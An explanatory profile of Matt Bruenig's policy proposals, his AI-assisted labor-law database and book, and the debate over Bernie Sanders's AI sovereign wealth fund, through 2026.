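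The press gave the plan a lot of attention for the work of such a small think tank, but legislators gave it much less. The Intercept quoted an Alaska state senator, Bill Wielechowski, who liked the idea of a national fund but called how to pay for it "a good question". In 2016, before Bruenig's paper, Hillary Clinton's campaign had studied an Alaska-style dividend and dropped it because it could not make the numbers work. In June 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on leading AI companies' stock, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026).

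### The Family Fun Pack

In February 2019, Bruenig's *Family Fun Pack* proposed the separate child allowance as one of seven benefits for families, most of them already common in Europe.

| Benefit | What families would get |
|---|---|
| Baby box | Clothes, diapers and other basics about three months before the birth, in a box that doubles as a bassinet |
| Parental leave | 36 paid weeks per child; a couple gets 18 each and can transfer up to 14 of them |
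| Child care | A free public place from six months to age three, or a weekly payment for care at home |
| Pre-kindergarten | A free public place from age three to five |
| School lunch | A free lunch for every child in public child care or school |
| Health care | Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, for everyone under 26, with no charges |
| Child allowance | $300 a month for every child under 18 |

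Leave pay would replace all of a parent's earnings up to a full-time minimum wage of $15,080 a year and 66 percent of earnings above that, with benefits capped at about $50,300. A parent who had earned $40,000 would receive pay at a yearly rate of about $31,500. Parents with no recent earnings would still get the minimum wage, whereas the FAMILY Act, the leading Democratic bill of the time, offered them nothing.

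The payment for care at home was $110 a week. Bruenig calculated it by dividing a child-care worker's median annual pay of $22,290 by four, the number of children one worker might look after. That gives $107 a week, so he seems to have swapped two digits in the pay figure. The home payment is worth far less than a public place. It comes to about $5,700 a year, while center-based infant care cost nearly $16,000 by an estimate he later used, so parents would have good reason to take the public place even if they would rather stay home.

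The argument for all this extends his earlier one about market income. Bruenig imagined two couples who each earn $80,000, one with two children and one with none. The parents get no extra pay to cover the roughly $468,000 they will spend raising the children to 18. He called this the mere addition problem. A second problem, the lifecycle income problem, is that people have children when they are young and their pay is low. The average age at first birth was 26.6, but median personal earnings peaked at 44. Newborns were 32 percent more likely to be poor than 15-year-olds, mostly because their parents were younger.

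This is also why he wanted universal benefits. A means test sorts families by income, but Bruenig's two couples have identical incomes, so it would treat them alike and leave the parents half a million dollars behind. He would instead collect more from the rich through taxes. He also expected benefits that went to every parent to be very hard for a later government to repeal. In Current Affairs (2019) he compared the pack with the narrower plans of Democratic presidential candidates, including Kamala Harris's means-tested tax credits, and called those plans "as inadequate as they are uninspiring".

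Bruenig gave no total cost for the Family Fun Pack, an odd omission in a plan for Congress. In *The Argument in the Family Fun Pack*, Bruenig (2022) explained that think tanks normally produce statistics on whom a plan will help, but that he had chosen to make his case on egalitarian logic instead. The child allowance alone would have cost about $263 billion a year for the country's 73 million children, before subtracting the child tax credit and other tax breaks it was to replace.

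Reviewers took the Family Fun Pack seriously, even on the right. The conservative Institute for Family Studies thought it flawed but "a much stronger blueprint than other proposals" if the country were going to expand welfare that much. Its influence on legislation is harder to establish. Congress paid most families up to $300 a month per child in the second half of 2021, but senators had proposed similar payments in 2017, before the pack. The 2021 payments also went through the tax system, and Bruenig criticized them for missing very poor families who file no tax return.

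In July 2026, a closer match appeared in Project 2029, a set of proposals for the next Democratic president. It included a free child-care place or $1,000 a month for each child under five, according to *'Project 2029' floats free child care—or $1,000 to stay home* (Foxman, 2026). The project's director is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, the think tank whose president Bruenig had insulted in 2016. The idea may not have come from Bruenig, since Finland has offered parents a similar choice for decades.

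### Public power and public housing

Two shorter plans called for the government to build things itself. One, from January 2019, proposed a larger role for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that serves nearly 10 million people in seven southeastern states. Congress would order the TVA to stop using coal and gas by a fixed date, such as 2027, and let it build clean power plants across the country. Existing law confines the TVA to roughly the area it served in 1957 and caps its debt at $30 billion. Under the plan, it could issue unlimited federally guaranteed "green power bonds," and Congress would subsidize its prices so that customers' bills did not rise much.

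The 2027 deadline for ending the TVA's use of coal and gas was very ambitious. Their share of its power had fallen from 68 percent in 2007 to 46 percent in 2018, or two points a year, and reaching zero by 2027 would have required a drop of about five points a year. The TVA expected the share to be 41 percent by then. Public ownership had not made the TVA a leader in clean energy, but *The Future of the Tennessee Valley Authority*, in The Regulatory Review, describes work by scholars who blame its "decidedly mixed" record on design choices that Congress could fix.

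HuffPost and Newsweek covered the plan when it came out. Sanders later called for the TVA to run entirely on renewable energy (The Rural Blog, 2020), but there is no sign that he got this from 3P, whose plan would have kept nuclear power.

The housing paper, by the journalist Ryan Cooper and the researcher Saoirse Gowan, came out in 2018. Cooper and Gowan wanted the government to pay for ten million homes over ten years, and they cited the success of public building in Austria and Sweden. Sweden built about a million homes between 1965 and 1974 for a population of around 8 million, so the American program would have been only about a quarter as large per person. Washington Monthly discussed the paper in its profile of Bruenig that year. Representative Ilhan Omar's Homes for All Act of 2019 had a similar target of 12 million homes. She may have drawn on the paper, but the similarity doesn't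 establish that she did.

### The child-care bill of 2021

Members of Congress used Bruenig's work in the fall of 2021, though not in a way he would have chosen. Democrats were trying to pass Build Back Better, President Biden's large social spending bill, which included child care subsidies. In an October 20 post for the People's Policy Project (2021), Bruenig warned that the child care plan would sharply raise prices for the middle class.

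The bill would have raised child-care workers' pay toward that of elementary school teachers. Parents who qualified for subsidies would not have paid for the raises, because the government would have covered everything above a set share of their income, from nothing for the poorest to at most 7 percent. But in 2022 only families with incomes below their state's median would have qualified. The limit would have risen to 115 percent of the median in 2023 and 130 percent in 2024, then disappeared. Until then, families above it would have paid the full price, including the cost of the raises.

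Bruenig estimated what center-based infant care would cost if child-care workers earned as much as elementary teachers. He started with the Center for American Progress's figure of $15,888 a year, of which $9,480 went to wages. The median child-care worker earned $25,460 and the median elementary teacher $60,660, so matching teachers' pay required a 138 percent raise. Raising the $9,480 by 138 percent adds $13,082, for a new price of $28,970.

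In a state where the median household income matched the national figure of $67,521, a family earning just under that amount, the limit for subsidies, would pay at most 2 percent of its income for child care, or about $1,350 a year. With one more dollar of income, it would owe the full $28,970. Bruenig noted that some couples could afford child care only if one of them quit work, even though the program was meant to help parents keep their jobs. He proposed opening the subsidies to families of every income from the first year or, better still, making child care free for everyone, as the bill would do for pre-kindergarten.

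The bill's defenders answered in Politico, and Bruenig went through their replies in a second post for the People's Policy Project (2021). Rasheed Malik of the Center for American Progress said Bruenig had treated the bill's hoped-for end point as if it would arrive in the first year. He also argued that there were too few child-care places to subsidize everybody at once, and that poorer families would lose out if richer ones could compete for them. Melissa Boteach of the National Women's Law Center said the fair comparison was with doing nothing, which would push more women out of work.

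Malik was probably right about the timing. The wage rule also referred to teachers "with similar credentials and experience", and many child-care workers have no degree, so the gap between the two medians overstates the raise. Bruenig accepted that the increase might be nearer $7,200. But his first estimate was close to an independent one from Washington's education agency, which had modeled a nearly identical wage rule and found that it would add about $12,000 per child in most centers, according to another post by the People's Policy Project (2021). Washington is an expensive city, so the national figure could well be lower. None of the defenders Bruenig quoted offered their own number for families above the limit, and Malik's point about scarce places depends on the assumption that those families would have to wait.

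The defenders' published estimates were about other families. The Center for American Progress calculated that a family earning 135 percent of the median would save about $5,000 to $6,500 a year in most states. Under the version Bruenig criticized, that family would have received no subsidy until 2025. In November, the House revised the income limits to 125 percent of the median in the second year and 150 percent in the third (First Five Years Fund, 2021), so the same family would have qualified in 2024. The first-year limit stayed at the median, and the revised bill added a permanent limit of 250 percent.

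House Republicans quickly used the $13,000 figure in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Top 5 Reasons to Oppose Democrats’ Toddler Tax* (2021), crediting it to 3P, "a liberal think tank". In their opening paragraph they wrote that the plan "could" raise costs by that much for middle-class families, but in the first of their five reasons they wrote that it "will cost working families at least $13,000 more". They did not mention that Bruenig wanted to fix the problem with larger subsidies.

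Boteach had worried that public criticism would get child care cut from the package. Bruenig answered that he was not a legislative strategist and that pointing out flaws in welfare plans was about three-quarters of what he did. The whole bill died in the Senate because Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, would not support it, according to The New Republic's *Is Universal Childcare the Democrats’ Winning Issue This Year?* Manchin complained publicly mainly about inflation, the national debt and the bill's total cost, so Bruenig's posts probably made little difference.

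## Labor-law publishing and writing on AI and jobs, 2023–2026

Bruenig kept writing about economic policy after the child-care fight. In *What the "Abundance Agenda" Leaves Out* (2025), a Jacobin review of Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, he liked much of the book but thought its emphasis on growth and innovation should be combined with egalitarian goals. His largest new project, though, returned to the subject of the labor board.

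### A free library of labor law

The NLRB publishes its rulings, but they are hard to search. In a post for OnLabor, a labor-law blog, Bruenig called the agency's website "basically unusable" and said the alternative was a commercial service such as Westlaw, which costs thousands of dollars a year. Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he started using large language models, the programs behind chatbots like it, to build something cheaper.

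Bruenig's free website, NLRB Research, has two searchable databases. One contains the law, and the other contains every document posted to the Board's public case files since 2010. Both update automatically. Bruenig uses language models to summarize new documents and posts the summaries in a newsletter, NLRB Edge.

By February 2026 the legal database contained more than 116,000 documents, according to Bruenig's *The National Labor Relations Book* (2026). Over 66,000 were Board decisions, including every one published since 1935. About 13,000 more came from regional directors, who rule first on election questions, and from administrative law judges, who hear unfair labor practice cases before the Board does. The rest were mainly court rulings, memos and briefs.

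The Cleveland Law Library recommended the database to its readers in March 2025. NLRB Edge had reached 449 issues by mid-October 2026 and had hundreds of paying subscribers, although the issues are free, according to Reletter's directory entry, *NLRB Edge*. Bruenig intends the tools for law students, union staff and ordinary workers, but employers' lawyers can use them too. He slightly understates the free competition, since the NLRB (2026) posts its own weekly summaries. NLRB Edge comes out more often and also summarizes rulings by administrative law judges.

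A typical entry, from October 8, 2026, concerns a small coffee shop in Lancaster, New York. It opens with the case's name, citation and number, 03-CA-306479, followed by the outcome. A labor lawyer can tell from the number that the Board's Buffalo region handled the case and that the charge was against an employer. The Board reversed a judge's finding about one of four coworkers and held that the employee had not voluntarily quit. Someone who quits usually can't claim to have been illegally fired. The citation looks wrong. It places the decision in volume 357 of the Board's reports, which dates from 2011, while other decisions from that fall are in volume 375.

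In February 2026 Bruenig used the database to produce an introductory book on labor law. A program counted how often later documents cite each of nearly 70,000 Board and Supreme Court decisions, and he built the book around the 100 most cited. He got the idea from a college friend who had prepared for a trip to East Africa by learning the most frequent words in the Swahili Wikipedia.

One of them is *Wright Line*, a 1980 decision on how to tell whether an employer punished someone for union activity. The Board's General Counsel, who acts as prosecutor, must first prove that protected activity was a motivating factor in the punishment. The employer can then try to show that it would have done the same anyway. The program found the 100 most recent decisions that cite *Wright Line*. Google's Gemini Flash wrote up to 100 words on how each one had applied the rule, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet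 combined these notes into a single brief. Each brief took a little over ten minutes to generate, so the whole set took about 17 hours.

Neither model received the text of the 1980 decision, so the briefs show readers how the Board uses the rule now, which is what most of them need. But Bruenig concedes that recent cases may contradict each other or rely on rulings the Board has since overturned, and that the models have trouble sorting this out. He checked the finished briefs for major mistakes and edited some of them. He argues that models given the relevant text invent far less than a chatbot answering a legal question without it, and the links to every source make checking easy. Still, the briefs draw on 10,000 short notes, and an error in one of those notes is hard to notice when reading a brief.

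### Work for unions

The Argument, an online magazine where Bruenig is a columnist, lists four unions he has worked for: the Machinists, the Service Employees (SEIU), the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) and the United Auto Workers (UAW). His work for the first two began with student placements he held by the summer of 2013. His 2013 biography doesn't mention the UFCW or the UAW, so he most likely worked for them after law school. It is unclear whether he was on staff or an outside lawyer, and his biographies give no dates.

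Bruenig has also brought cases on his own initiative. He filed unfair labor practice charges, which anyone can do, against the National Basketball Association over a rule that lets its commissioner punish players for statements harmful to the league. In 2026 he was working on a dispute in which the California State University Employees Union had extended the probation of one of its own staff members. He used the dispute in NLRB Edge to explore whether AI could write a winning arbitration brief.

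Bruenig sympathizes with unions, but not in their role as employers. In October 2026, NLRB Edge covered a Board ruling that a UFCW local had broken the law in dealing with its own employees' union. He has been just as critical of liberal nonprofits, particularly the American Civil Liberties Union, which he accused of asking President Trump's labor board to weaken protections for workers who speak up.

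### The fight over the Board's structure

Labor law has little effect if the Board can't enforce it, and employers have been trying in court to stop the Board from doing so. The best-known case involves SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which fired eight employees in 2022 after they helped write an open letter criticizing him. The Board's lawyers issued a complaint in January 2024. SpaceX replied that the Board itself was unconstitutional.

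Bruenig's Jacobin article *The Fifth Circuit Ruled That the NLRB Is Unconstitutional* (2025) sets out the employers' reasoning. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the employers argue that he can't do that at the NLRB because its members and judges are too hard to fire. They conclude that the Board's structure is probably unconstitutional and that merely facing a case there does an employer irreparable harm. The claim about harm is crucial because courts rarely pause a proceeding before deciding whether it is lawful unless waiting would do damage they couldn't undo later.

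In 2024 Bruenig predicted that the Supreme Court probably wouldn't destroy the Board, but that the Board would be unable to operate in many states during the litigation. He was partly right. On August 19, 2025, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let SpaceX and two other companies keep their cases frozen (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win*, 2025). A month later, *Labor Law Gap Remains in Fifth Circuit Until High Court Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that employers there seemed guaranteed to win such orders. But the problem did not spread far. Proskauer (2025), a law firm that represents employers, named six other appeals courts that had rejected the Fifth Circuit's approach or strongly suggested they would. A union asked the Supreme Court to step in that October, and the Court declined.

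In January 2026 the National Mediation Board, which oversees labor relations at railroads and airlines, concluded that SpaceX fell under the law it administers because "space transport includes air travel." The NLRB dismissed its complaint against SpaceX on February 9 for lack of jurisdiction, as Proskauer recounted, without deciding whether the firings were legal.

Courts continued to consider the constitutional question in cases that did not involve SpaceX. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired at will. Proskauer (2026) considers it highly likely that the same reasoning covers the NLRB, though the Court has not said so and left open whether Congress can protect members of bodies that mainly decide cases. Challenges to the Board's structure also reached the appeals courts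 for the Third and Ninth Circuits, which let the underlying cases continue. Landesman (2026) reported that in August the Senate confirmed James Macy to the third Republican seat on the Board.

Bruenig's larger prediction has held up so far, since the Board was still issuing decisions in October 2026. If presidents can fire its members at will, employers also lose much of their reason for freezing cases, although the status of its judges is still unsettled. But the Board's reading of the law could then change completely with each president, so a book based on its latest decisions would quickly become outdated. Bruenig thinks that even without these lawsuits, the Board's backlog will persist until employers who break the law face serious penalties.

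### AI and jobs

According to Bruenig, legal reference books often take dozens or even hundreds of lawyers to write. He made one with a few programs and his own editing, so he had reason to take AI's threat to jobs seriously. In the OnLabor post, he wrote that law seemed especially vulnerable and that workers' advocates had "no choice but to keep up". He also said job losses are harder to bear in the United States because it lacks universal health insurance and generous unemployment benefits.

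Bruenig turned to the policy question in *AI could destroy the labor market*, a March 2026 column for The Argument. The column starts with a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. Asked how to deal with unemployment caused by AI, 54 percent of Americans chose "creating good-paying jobs" and 17 percent chose "direct income support". Forty-nine percent favored a special tax on those who profit from AI. Bruenig disputed the assumption behind the questions that AI calls for new kinds of policy, and argued that "the most boring, well-established social democratic policy approaches" would do.

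His reasoning depends on separating AI's direct effects from its effects on the distribution of income and wealth. Direct effects may include students using it to cheat or lonely people replacing friends with AI companions. These are hard to predict, and each will probably need its own remedy. But a translator who loses her job to AI has no market income, just like a miner whose pit has closed. An unemployment benefit can support both without anyone having to predict which jobs AI will take.

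Health insurance is a good example, because many Americans lose it when they lose their jobs. Bruenig has long supported Medicare for All, a single-payer plan. In *Medicare for All Savings Are Real*, from late 2026, he estimated that it could save $519 billion in billing and insurance overhead in 2028. He had explained the source of such savings in *Blame Health Insurers for Exorbitant Health Care Costs*, using a 2020 Congressional Budget Office study. Of every $100 paid to a private insurer, the insurer keeps $16 and the hospital receives $84, about $16 of which goes to overhead. Single-payer would save only part of that $32, since public insurance also has running costs. According to Scientific American, researchers at Yale also count other savings, such as lower drug prices and fewer avoidable hospital stays, so their totals are not directly comparable to his.

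The poll is a bigger problem for Bruenig than he acknowledges, because voters preferred jobs to income support by about three to one, and Congress would have to pass the benefits he wants. The Nordic welfare states he admires rely heavily on taxes on wages and spending, in countries where most adults work. They could probably absorb a few extra points of unemployment, but if AI destroyed the labor market, there would be far fewer wages to tax, and the money would have to come from the owners of capital. Bruenig's answer since 2018 has been for the public to own much more of the capital.

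### The Sanders fund

Bernie Sanders proposed something similar for AI companies in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and introduced a bill on June 18, 2026. According to Newsday (2026), any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would owe a one-time tax of 50 percent of its stock, payable in shares. Large companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote them. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

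Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent yearly dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but a 5 percent dividend is doubtful. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. At their valuations that June, a half stake in each would have been worth about $0.9 trillion in total, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from bigger and richer firms. Yet large technology companies typically pay dividends of less than 1 percent of their market value. To pay out 5 percent, the fund would have to force companies to pay much higher dividends or keep selling shares, and selling would shrink the public's half.

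Sanders also said the public would not lose money if the AI boom collapsed, which is true in the sense that it would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the shares halved in value, a 5 percent payment that people might have come to rely on would fall to about $500.

President Trump and OpenAI have suggested a much milder version, in which companies would donate shares voluntarily. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* that industry sources put the likely donation at 1 to 5 percent. At Sanders's valuations and payout rate, even 5 percent would give each person about $100 a year.

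Legal scholars writing for the LPE Project say that Sanders put their idea for an AI equity tax into practice, and no one has shown that the design came from Bruenig. But Bruenig defended it in the Jacobin article *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026). He found neither the AI skeptics nor the opponents of public ownership convincing. He summarized Sanders's case as three claims: the companies should pay for the human writing and art their models learned from, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the public would receive the gains. Bruenig has long made the third argument himself. The first is weaker support for this bill, because people all over the world produced the writing and art, but only Americans would get the money.

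The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but prefer other means. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they warned that a government holding half of these companies would want their share prices to rise, and so would be tempted to loosen rules and tolerate the mistreatment of workers. They would tax the industry instead, for example on its data centers' energy use. To influence the technology, they want governments to build public AI models that private companies would have to match or beat. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, though Schneier and Nathan Sanders admit it can't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance.

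Their main example is Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway collects much of its oil revenue through taxes, so a tax can create the same dependence. A government that taxed data centers' electricity would also have a reason to want more of them. Ownership probably makes the temptation stronger, since one lenient decision could immediately add billions to the fund's value. The public AI model is easier to reconcile with Bruenig's views. In 2019 he proposed a public competitor in electricity, and a government could build its own AI model while owning shares in private AI companies.

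Other critics on the left also preferred taxes. Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, objected that the fund would lead Americans to see themselves as investors in AI companies when the government could "just tax OpenAI". Dean Baker, who had wanted Bruenig's 2018 fund to give up its votes, opposed this one altogether. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he cited Trump's use of government power to enrich himself as a reason to keep the federal government out of running companies. He favored higher corporate taxes, tougher antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks, and wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that "we have all the tools needed". Bruenig had made a very similar argument in March.

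The *Slaughter* decision, which the Court issued eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, makes Baker's worry more serious. It may let a president fire the members of the supposedly independent commission at will. The bipartisan list would limit whom he could appoint in their place, but it would not stop him from threatening sitting members.

Bruenig's own American Solidarity Fund would avoid one weakness of the Sanders plan. If competition keeps AI cheap, much of the profit may go to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use it, and a fund holding only AI companies would miss that money. Bruenig's 2018 plan would have taken 3 percent of every listed American company, including those that only use AI. In *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI*, Ben Ritz (2026) of the centrist Progressive Policy Institute pointed out that sovereign wealth funds normally take small stakes in many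 companies. He was mainly objecting to government control, but investing this way also spreads the risk.
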